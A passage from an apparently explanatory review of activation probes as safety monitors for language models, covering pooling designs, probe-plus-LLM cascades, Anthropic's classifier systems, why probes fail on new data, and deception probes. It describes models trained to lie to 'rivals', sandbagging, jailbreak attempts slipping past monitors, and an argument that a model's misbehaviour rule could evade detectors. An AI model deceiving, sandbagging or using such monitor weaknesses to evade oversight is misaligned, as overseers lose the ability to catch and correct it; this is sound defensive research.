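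Rolling attention avoided both extremes without training on long texts. The attention probe that was also trained on long texts, which took much more compute, had a weighted error of 2.38%, only slightly lower than the two best probes in the table. Every probe with a tolerable false alarm rate still had trouble with multi-turn attacks, perhaps because the training data included only 41 such attacks. All the classifiers, including the language models, were also still vulnerable to deliberate evasion.

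I don't think the linear rows are a fair test of linear probes in general. Kramár and colleagues also tried their designs on 12 public datasets with another Google model, Gemma 2 9B. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression had reached 0.944 on the same data in earlier work. They blame training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. Attention pooling and the design from the automated search both reached 0.975, so no design beat plain attention when the test texts resembled the training texts.

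Some of the test sets also seem to have been small. The published error rates on harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests 61 conversations. Nearly all the rates on long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests 231 texts, so the difference between rolling attention and the searched design on long attacks would be four texts.

The ranking also depends on how much a missed attack counts. The weighted error in the table counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and an earlier version counted it fifty times as heavily. Under that earlier weighting, with thresholds chosen for it, rolling attention had a weighted error of 0.88% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.32%. Plain attention scored 0.94%, better than Flash, even though it missed 92% of long attacks. A builder should settle these weights before comparing designs, because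 a design can have a low weighted error and still fail almost completely on one kind of text.

### Random starts and automated search

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starts. Picking the start that did best on validation data, instead of the median one, lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but by only 0.3 points for a typical design. The best design's error was about 4 points lower than the linear mean probe's, and they conclude that choosing a design deserves more effort than choosing a start. For many designs, another start would have done much better on the test data than the one they picked, so selection might have helped more if the validation data had been closer to real use.

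The 100 random starts were repeatedly resampled, and a winner picked each time, to check whether the ranking of designs depended on lucky starts. Rolling attention beat both linear probes in every resample and plain attention in more than 99% of them. It beat the searched design in 51%, which is no evidence of a difference. This procedure measures only the variation due to random starts, not the variation due to which texts were in the test.

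The searched design came from AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. Early on, it rediscovered MultiMax, with a learned weight added for each head. The final design takes both the highest and the lowest value over all tokens and multiplies scores by learned gates. On the measure it was optimising, the search closed about half the gap between the attention probe's score and a perfect score.

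Part of this gain was probably noise, since the search could also improve its scores by finding designs that happened to start well. The gain was smaller on the final test than during the search. The search also used long texts, among other data, to score candidate designs, though not to train their weights, so the chosen design's success on long texts is weaker evidence of generalisation than rolling attention's.

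### When a plain average does better

Pooling with learned attention doesn't always beat taking a plain mean. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared pooling methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One task was to detect high-stakes situations, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. On held-out prompts like those in training, attention had an AUROC of 0.996 and logistic regression with mean pooling had 0.993. On 2,984 real conversations, which differed from the training prompts, mean pooling did better, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.755 for attention. Logistic regression with mean pooling also did best on new kinds of deception, with an AUROC of 0.722.

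An attention probe has to learn how much weight to give each token as well as what to detect, and both have to generalise to new data. Taking the mean adds no weights that could overfit the training texts. But the mean's lead of 0.019 is small, and Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer using a mean-pooled probe, which may have favoured the mean. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* had found attention among the best methods for the same task on a larger model.

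For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, mean pooling performed worst. The best probe on new data used only the last token and had an AUROC of 0.879. The replies in this dataset follow a template and differ mainly in their final words, so averaging diluted the difference. Attention did almost as well as the best probe because it could learn to favour the end of the reply. These results suggest using a mean if the evidence is likely to be spread through the text, the last token if it always comes at the end, and a window or maximum if it could be anywhere.

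### Covariance pooling

Averaging activations also loses information about which features occur together. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) describes this as keeping the first-order statistics of the token vectors and collapsing the second-order ones. Suppose feature a is present at the first two of four tokens. In one text, feature b is present at the same two tokens, and in another it is present at the other two. Both features average 0.5 in both texts, so a probe on the averages can't tell the texts apart. The average of the product ab differs between them, because it is 0.5 in the first text and 0 in the second.

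Covariance pooling computes many such averages. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, describe a version that learns k weighted sums l₁ to l_k of an activation's coordinates and another k, r₁ to r_k. It then fills a k × k table with

C_ab = average over all tokens of (l_a·x)(r_b·x),

and the text's score is a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant. This is the same as applying a quadratic probe of rank at most k to every token and averaging the results. The probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues used to detect sabotage belongs to this family, which they credit to Dooms and co-authors. Their version uses one set of weighted sums for both sides and subtracts the averages first.

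The table stays the same size regardless of text length, and the computation needed to produce it grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. Shuffling the activations doesn't change the result, so the probe can use word order only as far as the activations already reflect it. With covariance pooling, the effect of harmful tokens on the average still shrinks as the text gets longer. In the earlier example, the average squared score is 5.28 at 500 tokens and 4.06 at 10,000, compared with 4 when no token is harmful.

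Sarfati and colleagues used these probes to predict whether a language model's forecast of a real event would be right. Covariance and attention probes ranked the forecasts about equally well, but the attention probes were overconfident. When a probe is well calibrated, about 70% of the forecasts it gives a 70% probability are right. The probabilities from the researchers' chosen covariance probe were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.3 for the model's own stated probabilities. On another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the best covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.790 and a mean-pooled probe 0.768, but the two used different layers, and 0.790 was the highest of many results. On the larger GLM-4.5-Air, the researchers preferred an attention probe.

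### Passing doubtful texts to a language model

Every pooling method leaves some texts with inconclusive scores, so a cascade uses two thresholds. The monitor lets a text through if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is at or above the upper one, and sends it to a language model for classification if the score falls in between. This resembles early stopping in a polynomial probe, except that a language model replaces the higher-degree terms.

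If a share f of texts goes to the language model, the average cost per text is

cost of the probe + f × cost of the language model.

In the Gemini study, the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. Running the probe on every text and passing on 8% therefore costs about 8.01% as much as sending every text to the language model, and almost all of that goes to running the language model. This assumes that the doubtful texts are of average length, and the cost is higher if they tend to be longer.

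A cascade can make fewer mistakes than either of its classifiers alone. Suppose a probe is confident about 920 of 1,000 texts and gets 10 of them wrong, but gets 30 of the 80 doubtful ones wrong. The language model would get 20 of the 920 and 10 of the 80 wrong. The probe alone makes 40 mistakes and the language model alone makes 30. The cascade makes 20, because each classifier handles the texts it is better at.

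Kramár and colleagues found an efficient way to choose the thresholds. They sort the validation texts by probe score and start by sending all of them to the language model. Letting the probe clear the lowest-scoring text or flag the highest-scoring one saves one call and changes the total error, which can fall if the probe is right where the language model is wrong. The choices at the two ends don't affect each other, so the builder can compute and smooth an error curve for each end separately, then repeatedly take whichever step adds the least error per call saved.

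The smoothing comes from choosing thresholds at random. A monitor that uses one pair of thresholds for a random half of its texts and another pair for the rest gets the average cost and error of the two. Random choice is never needed to reach the lowest error, because the average of two errors is never below the smaller one. Kramár and colleagues also prefer fixed thresholds for security, since a user could resubmit a text until a random monitor let it through.

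They found that a cascade that passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. (An appendix gives this share as about 3%.) A cheaper setting, at about one fiftieth of Flash's cost, still had a lower error than Flash alone. Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending.

The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than both of its parts is weak, though its saving in cost is much more certain. The 95% error bars are wide and overlap at most settings, and the researchers warn against relying on the order. They also swept the thresholds on the test data, so the lowest error on the curve is probably a little too low. The error bars are rough, because they cover only the random starts for the probe and only the sampling of test texts for Flash. The researchers combine them by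 approximating the cascade's error as a weighted average of the two separate errors. This approximation can't be exact where the cascade beats both parts, because an average is never below the smaller of two numbers.

### Anthropic's cheap monitors

Anthropic published a simpler cascade in June 2025, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. The monitor clears every text that scores below a single threshold and sends the rest to a large classifier. They trained on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons, and compared their probes with separate language models of several sizes.

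A mean-pooled linear probe did worse than the smallest of these classifiers, which used about 0.6% as much computation as the model it protected. With a moving average instead of mean pooling, the probe matched a classifier that used about 2% as much. A probe on the last token did about as well when the researchers appended a question asking whether the text was harmful, but processing the question took extra computation.

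A classifier made by retraining the last layer of the large model performed almost as well as a separate model a quarter of the large model's size. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further improvement, so most of the benefit of a more expressive classifier came from retraining one layer.

Using either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage of a cascade cut costs more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Anthropic keeps the true costs confidential, but the post gives illustrative figures. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the large classifier and passes on 5% of harmless texts, the total is 5.1% of the cost of running the large classifier on every text. The cascade is vulnerable to attacks that the probe clears, because the large classifier never sees them. The researchers had not tested the probes against people trying to fool them and said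 that such testing was necessary before deployment.

### Training for "harmful anywhere"

The 2025 probes were trained on averages, but the monitor then used the highest moving average. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed the training to match how the monitor is used. Their monitor gives a running score while Claude is writing, but the labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges have the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, an ordinary loss applied at every token would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening.

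They made two changes to training. The first averages the scores over the last 16 tokens at each position, so one stray token can't raise an alarm. The second weights the loss at each position in proportion to e^score. With the scores from the earlier example, a position at −2 has about 3,000 times less weight than one at +6. Calling the opening of a harmful exchange harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot. Each change helped on its own, and both together worked best. In use, the probe replaces the 16-token window with a moving average, since that needs only one stored number.

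The probe is still linear, but it reads every layer. Roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded attempts to get harmful information succeeded against it, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. The probe was almost as good as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging their scores worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining two language models, probably because the probe and the language model make different mistakes.

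The final system runs the probe on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier. The verdict then depends on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table compares this system with earlier versions and gives each one's compute relative to the first, which reads prompts and answers separately.

| System | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
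|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost formula explains the last two rows. The small language model accounted for about 77% of the 27.8, or 21.4. The larger one costs about three times as much per exchange, so running it on all traffic would cost 64, and running it on 10% adds 6.4. In the final system, the first stage costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the second stage costs 3.5. Replacing the small language model with a probe therefore removed most of the remaining cost. A factor of two or three in the fortyfold saving over the 150 comes from the cheaper second-stage classifier, not the probe.

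Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation for Claude Opus 4.0 and an 87% drop in refusals. The drop is measured against the 0.38% refusal rate in the original system's first publication. In the table, a version of that design with newly set thresholds refused only 0.073%, and the other two systems without a probe refused less than the final one. The probe greatly reduced the computation the monitor needs, but these figures don't show that it reduced false alarms.

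## Finding out why a probe fails on new data

A probe that did well in testing may fail on new data because its family is too simple for the new cases, or because it learned the wrong rule in training. These faults need different remedies, since a richer family trained on the same misleading examples will often make the same mistakes. The builder should first check whether the AUROC has fallen or only the accuracy at the old threshold. If the AUROC has held up, the probe still ranks cases as well as before and needs only a new threshold. Otherwise, she can work through the following steps in order, using labelled examples of the new data, and stop when a probe succeeds on held-out cases.

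| Step | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrain the same family at the same layer | The family was expressive enough for the new data, so the old training data or a change in the model caused the failure | Whether one such probe can handle old and new data together, and whether it detects the intended property |
| 2. Train a richer family | The simple family was too weak at this layer | Whether the network or the probe combines the features |
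| 3. Try other layers | The property is easier to read elsewhere in the network | Whether the network uses it |
| 4. Add examples | The family could represent the rule but needed more data to learn it | Whether more examples or new kinds of example made the difference |

If every step fails, the activations may lack the information, but the labels may also be unreliable or the rule too hard to learn.

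### Retraining the same family

Several studies from 2026 found that the first step was enough. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes that score each token with a weighted sum. On the task of detecting whether a reply follows the user's instructions, the probes had a mean AUROC of only 0.71 when trained on 590 examples that language models wrote from a short description of the concept. The same kind of probe scored 0.980 in cross-validation on the evaluation data, so this kind of probe could represent the rule and the artificial conversations were at fault. Training data was also the problem for the attention probes, which missed attacks in long texts until their training included such texts.

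A retrained probe may succeed for the wrong reason, because the new dataset can also have accidental patterns. One check is to compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the words or characters of the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) did this for probes that detect harmful requests. In one test set, XSTest, the harmless prompts are written to contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" The probes' AUROC on XSTest was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text classifier's. On a second set, it was 0.03 to 0.20 higher, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't.

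A probe trained on the new data may succeed there even if no single probe in the same family works on both datasets. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of features a and b, and b is absent from all the old texts and present in all the new ones. A linear probe that reads a is right on every old text, and one that reads 1 − a is right on every new text, but no linear probe on a and b is right on both datasets. The builder should therefore train one probe on a mixture of the two datasets and test it on each separately. If it fails where the separate probes succeeded, she needs a more expressive family of probes or a way to tell which kind of text she has.

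### When two properties coincide in training

If two properties have the same value in every training example, the labels for one are also the labels for the other, and adding more examples of the same kind won't distinguish them. The probe may learn either property or a mixture of the two, and a test set with the same coincidence won't show which it learned.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, and the person who asks for it is either an ally or a rival. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. If a researcher trains a probe for the true bit using only conversations with allies, the probe could be learning either the true bit or the answer the model should give, because the two are always equal in those conversations.

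In the simplest version of the game, the model answers with the digit itself, so a third property, the token the model is about to produce, coincides with the other two. The probe could be reading that token. Jayabahu removes this possibility with randomised output codes. Each prompt names a new pair of letters and randomly assigns one to 0 and the other to 1. In the table's example, the bit is 1, L stands for 0 and K stands for 1.

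| Property | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter to produce | K | L |

In the next conversation, K might stand for 0, so a probe can't predict the prescribed answer by detecting which letter is coming. In the main experiments, the correlation between the prescribed answer and its letter's alphabetical position was never stronger than −0.05.

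The codes separate the prescribed answer from the letter, but only conversations with rivals separate it from the truth, because there the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. Reversing the labels changes an AUROC of A to 1 − A, so in these conversations a probe that had learned to predict the prescribed answer perfectly would have an AUROC of 0 as a detector of the true bit.

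The results came close to this. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards to play the game until it lied to rivals every time, and repeated the training with three random seeds. At the final layer, probes fitted to conversations with allies had a mean AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. Probes fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

The first result alone did not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. If the activations had held no information about the bit, the AUROC would have been about 0.5. Reversing the failed probe's sign would not produce the successful probe, because the reversed probe would be wrong about allies. The true bit is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the asker's role, so a linear probe that could read only those two properties could not have fitted both kinds of conversation.

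The probes fitted to both kinds had about 700 training examples, twice as many as the others, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers. More conversations with allies could not have separated the two labels, though they might have changed which one the probe learned. The prompt also states the bit, which is a more serious limitation because the successful probes may be detecting a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model worked out.

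Coinciding labels also don't always make a probe fail. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. On those models, probes fitted only to conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on the true bit.

A probe can be accurate on conversations with allies and still fail on conversations with rivals. In a further experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different system prompts telling it to deceive rivals. For one of these prompts, a probe fitted to conversations with allies under that prompt scored 0.080 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted under another system prompt and left unchanged scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both were 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies. Across 14 system prompts, the refitted probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 and the unchanged one from 0.875 to 1.000. An auditor who refits a probe for every condition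 could therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

The remedy is to list the properties that coincide with the label in the training data, then find examples where each property and the label differ. For deception, this requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which a builder may not have if nobody has yet caught the model doing it.

### Which prompts to contrast in training

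Builders who lack examples of a model intending to deceive often train deception probes on instructions to deceive instead. They put the same factual statement after two system prompts, one asking the model to be honest and the other asking it to be deceptive, and train a probe to tell which prompt was used. They are then using the prompt's request for deception as a proxy for the model's intent to deceive.

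Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B. They varied the pair of system prompts, the set of factual statements, the layer and the tokens used. The choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the system prompts explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They tried only three layers, and all the training sets consisted of factual statements, so the result doesn't show that the layer or the training data matter little in general.

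The researchers then tested whether detecting deception needs more than one probe. They wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and others that reworded the general contrast. The table gives the mean AUROC on ten test sets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pair of prompts | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 | 0.032 |
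| Best type of deception for each test set | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The last gain is partly due to luck, because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the test set. The probe that scored best on one half of a test set also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The researchers also created artificial test sets for each type of deception. The probe trained for the matching type beat the usual probe in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the best three in only 8. Choosing prompts to suit the expected type of deception therefore seems to help, but it doesn't reliably produce the best probe.

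Some of the usual probe's errors look like examples of Jayabahu's coinciding labels. In one test conversation, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. The usual probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that this probe may treat the truth as deceptive when a lie would suit the role. A probe trained on prompts about overt lies classified the answer correctly.

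Even the best-matched probes did much worse than linear probes can. Linear probes trained on 80% of each test set and tested on the rest reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Some of that performance may come from quirks of the test sets, but a lack of expressiveness can't explain why the original probes did so much worse.

### Fewer directions, better transfer

Restricting a probe to a narrower family can produce a better rule from the same training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained logistic probes on role-played deception by Llama-3.1-8B. The probes had AUROCs of 0.706 and 0.874 on two test sets about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in an evaluation.

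To test whether the probe family caused the failure, Yoo and Skapars found the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most (the top principal components). They then trained linear probes on each test set using only these directions, and the probes scored between 0.869 and 0.950 in cross-validation. The directions therefore contained most of the information needed, but training on the role-play data had given the original probes the wrong combination of them.

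The researchers then trained on role-play again but allowed the probe only a few of the 100 components. They added one component at a time, choosing whichever most improved the score on labelled test examples, and measured the result on held-out examples. With an average of 8 to 15 components, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. Every probe on 15 components is also a linear probe on the whole activation, so the original family already contained these better probes. Training on role-play had not produced them because other directions were more useful on the role-play data.

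This search is more useful for diagnosis than for building a monitor, since anyone with the labelled test examples could train on them directly. Yoo and Skapars also tried selecting components without test data. They had a language model describe each component from the training texts that scored highest and lowest on it, and rate how well the contrast would carry over to other settings. The 19 highest-rated components raised the AUROC to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading set but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. All these results come from one language model and one training dataset.

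### When the model has changed

A probe can also fail because the model has changed since the probe was trained, even if the texts have not. Duan (2026, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8 to 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, lowered it that much in 43 to 54% of cases. The AUROC fell that much in 57% of cases for probes that detected personal information, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

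Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases tested. The properties were therefore still linearly readable, but the old weights no longer fitted the activations. Duan also repaired probes without labels. The method runs the same texts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. It succeeded in all 111 cases that needed repair, though by a lenient standard: recovering half the lost AUROC or bringing it above 0.70. But the probes for personal information, which had suffered most, returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, from 0.855 before the update.

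Tsatsos found that even heavier training harmed probes much less. He took four base models' probes for harmful requests and applied them to two successors of each model, a chat model and a model trained on another model's written reasoning. The AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053, although the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

After a rotation by an angle θ, a fraction cos θ of the distance between the two averages still lies along the old direction. At 35 degrees this is 82%, which may be enough to keep nearly all the cases in the right order. The two studies may disagree mainly because they monitored different properties. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, as did Duan for the most stable probes. Even when the AUROC is stable, the old threshold may no longer work.

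### When retraining is not enough

If the same family of probes also fails on the new data, the builder tries a richer one. If she has few examples, a failure at this step is only weak evidence that the family is too simple.

She also has to train the richer probe on the data where the simple one failed. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) applied probes trained on a model's early layers to its late ones. An MLP probe was wrong in 83.4% of cases, about as often as a linear probe. This shows only that the rule the MLP learned on the early layers didn't work on the late ones. It doesn't support the paper's conclusion that a nonlinear probe can't recover the property, because an MLP trained on the late layers might have succeeded.

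Trying other layers can show whether the network does the missing step itself. In another version of Jayabahu's game, the model has to compute the bit. For example, the prompt might give the sizes of two queues and set the bit to 1 if the first is shorter, or, in other prompts, if it is longer. The bit is then the exclusive-or of which queue is longer and whether the rule sets the bit to 1 for shorter or for longer. On Gemma-2-9B, a linear probe trained on both allies and rivals stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to an AUROC of 1.000. This suggests that the network had computed the bit, which a quadratic probe's success at layer 16 could not have shown.

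The last step is to add examples, and the kind of example can matter more than the number. Checkervarty measured how many artificial examples a probe needed to reach half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for following instructions. When all the examples were of the same kind as the test cases, the median for each concept was between 7 and 11.

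Instructions needed more because there are many ways to disobey them, such as refusing without reason or contradicting a document the user supplied, and examples of one taught the probe little about another. If a probe's scores have stopped improving, its builder should therefore try new kinds of example before generating more of the old ones. Many negative examples may partly make up for a shortage of positive ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports encouraging results for this approach, but cautions that one of its tasks, spam detection, is easy for modern language models.

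A probe may do worse on new data because the data contain less information about the property, in which case no probe could do much better. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, a task for which the best possible predictions are known. When the data changed, the probes' R² for one quantity (the share of its variance they could predict) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The highest R² achievable from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probes' lower R² need not mean that the representation was damaged.

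Garg compares each score with that ceiling and with a floor, which is the best R² from a simple part of the input, here the stated uncertainty of each study. The floor was 0.01 before the change and 0.09 after it. The share of the available range that the probes covered was

before: (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78,

after: (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82.

The representation was therefore about as informative as before, relative to what the data allowed. Nobody knows this limit exactly for ordinary text, but a builder can estimate it from how well a strong language model or a careful reader predicts the labels. If careful readers can't agree on the labels, a richer probe is unlikely to help.

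### Rules that training cannot find

A probe family may contain the right rule even though no practical amount of training would find it. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) uses cryptography to argue that this limits what probes can detect.

The argument relies on pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function is a family of functions F_k, one for each secret key k of λ bits. Anyone who has the key can compute F_k(x) quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish F_k from a truly random function, even if it can choose inputs and see the outputs. Formally, let D be any algorithm that can query a function and then answers 0 or 1, with a running time that is polynomial in λ. The difference

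|Pr(D answers 1 when querying F_k) − Pr(D answers 1 when querying a random function)|

must be negligible, which means that for large λ it is smaller than 1 divided by any polynomial in λ.

Haralambiev considers a model that misbehaves on an input x exactly when, for example, the first bit of F_k(x) is 1. This happens on about half of all inputs. The theorem states that no efficient learner can predict whether the model will misbehave on new inputs with an accuracy more than negligibly above 50%. It makes four assumptions:

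- One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe this, though nobody has proved it, and it implies that pseudorandom functions exist.
- The model's rule uses a pseudorandom function in the way described.
- The learner has a number of examples and a running time that are at most polynomial in λ.
- The learner can query the model but cannot see inside it.

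The proof turns any successful learner into a way of recognising the pseudorandom function. Given an unknown function, we could train the learner on some of the function's outputs and then test it on new inputs. If the function were truly random, the learner would be right about half the time, because the new outputs would be independent of everything it had seen. If the learner did clearly better on F_k, this test would distinguish F_k from a random function, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

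A large enough MLP can represent such a rule, since it can carry out the same computation as someone with the key. But training can't find the right weights from a feasible number of examples. The MLP might fit every training label and still do no better than guessing on new inputs. Haralambiev concludes that the obstacle is learning the rule, not representing it, and that using a nonlinear probe instead of a linear one would not remove it.

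There is a strong objection to applying this to probes. A network that acts on the rule has to compute the result, and some activation must carry that result until it affects the output. Suppose the network writes the result, a single bit, along one direction at layer 20. A linear probe at that layer can read it, and a modest number of labelled examples could be enough to find the direction. This doesn't break the pseudorandom function, because the network has the key in its weights and has already done the hard computation.

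The proof applies only to a learner that predicts the bit for a new input without access to F_k(x), so it doesn't cover a probe that reads an activation containing the bit. Haralambiev claims that the theorem covers linear probes because a network's activations are efficiently computable from its input, but computing them efficiently requires the network's weights, which contain the key. Haralambiev acknowledges in the paper's appendix that the proof treats the network's computation as a black box. Extending the proof to a detector that can read the network's internals would need a stronger cryptographic assumption, and Haralambiev leaves that case as a conjecture.

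The theorem therefore applies to detectors that use only the text, and to probes on early activations if these reveal no more about the rule than the text does. It doesn't show that a probe must fail once the network has computed the result. For example, if every harmful answer began with one particular token and every harmless answer with another, a linear probe on the final activation could tell them apart by comparing the two tokens' scores.

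The theorem also limits how a model could acquire such a rule. Training a language model is itself an efficient algorithm, so a model, like a probe, can't learn a pseudorandom rule from labelled examples. Haralambiev hypothesises that some forms of safety training could push models towards rules this complex.

The paper's experiment doesn't test the theorem, because its models were hostile whenever a user asked about losing weight, and a classifier can easily learn to recognise that topic. The probes missed most of the hostility in one of the two models. Haralambiev had derived them from a handful of questions about honesty and danger, such as whether the model was telling the truth. He doesn't report retraining a probe on labelled cases of the hostility, and without that result, the failure could be due to the training data alone.

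## What a probe's result allows an interpreter or auditor to conclude

Researchers have often concluded more from probes than the results support. Belinkov quotes studies that took high accuracy as a sign of a representation's quality or the readability of its information, often without defining these terms. Other studies took low accuracy to mean that the network did not represent the property. The table gives narrower conclusions for four common outcomes.

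| Result on held-out data | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe succeeds | A weighted sum of this layer's activation predicts the property on data like the test data | The network uses the property |
| Only a nonlinear probe succeeds | The activation contains enough information to work the property out | The network has worked it out |
| No probe succeeds | These probes could not learn the property at this layer from these examples | The network lacks the information |
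| A probe on an untrained network does equally well | Training the network did not make the property easier for this probe to read | The trained network ignores the property |

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. For example, GloVe word vectors solved 75% of one set of analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") but less than 30% of a larger set. Studies can also use the same name for different features. One study of "gender" examined the change from "king" to "queen", while another examined the biases that a sentence about a nurse brings out.

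If a language model's answers reliably include a property that no probe has detected, some of its activations must still carry the information. The failure suggests that the probes were applied to the wrong layer or token, or were poorly trained.

### Removing what a probe finds

A network does not always rely on the properties that are easy to read from it, and Belinkov cites evidence for and against a link between the two. Lovering and co-authors found that models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property if that property had a short description length. Tamkin and co-authors found that the layers where probes did best were not the ones that mattered most when the network was trained further on the same task.

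A more direct test is to remove the property and see what changes. Elazar and co-authors introduced this method in 2021 as amnesic probing. For a linear probe with weights w, Barez and colleagues give the edited activation as

h̃ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w,

which subtracts the part of h that lies along w. If w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), then h·w = 10 and |w|² = 25, so the edit subtracts 0.4w and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The weighted sum w·h̃ is now zero. The same is true of every edited activation, so this probe can no longer tell any two cases apart. A new probe might still find the property along another direction, so researchers can train one on the edited activations, remove its direction as well, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. They then let the network continue from the edited activations and measure how much its performance falls.

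If edits meant to remove a property from a network's internals don't change its performance, the network may still use the property. It may hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the same output by another route, or the edits may have left the property in a nonlinear form. If performance does fall, the edits may have damaged something else.

In the earlier example of overlapping features, "about cats" had the direction (1, 0), "happy" had (0.6, 0.8), and the exact probe for cats had weights (1, −0.75). An unhappy text about cats has the activation (1, 0), and removing the probe's direction turns it into (0.36, 0.48), which is the activation of a text that has nothing to do with cats and a happiness of 0.6. If the network's output changed, the researcher might attribute to cats an effect that happiness caused. Removing (1, 0), the direction along which the network writes "cats", would have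 erased cats and left happiness perfectly readable, but a probe supplies only the weights that read the feature, not the direction that writes it.

Removing the same number of random directions shows how much damage any edit of that size does. The researcher should also check that probes for other properties still work after the edit.

### Changing an activation along the probe's direction

Amnesic probing tests whether the information is necessary for a behaviour, and activation patching tests whether it is sufficient. In patching, the researcher runs the network on one text with the property and one without it. She then replaces the part of the second text's activation that lies along the probe's direction with the corresponding part of the first's, and checks whether the output shifts towards the property. In steering, she adds a multiple of the direction to the activation instead. Barez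 and colleagues describe a direction for refusal, which is the average activation on prompts the model refuses minus the average on prompts it complies with. Changing activations along this direction strongly affects how often the model refuses.

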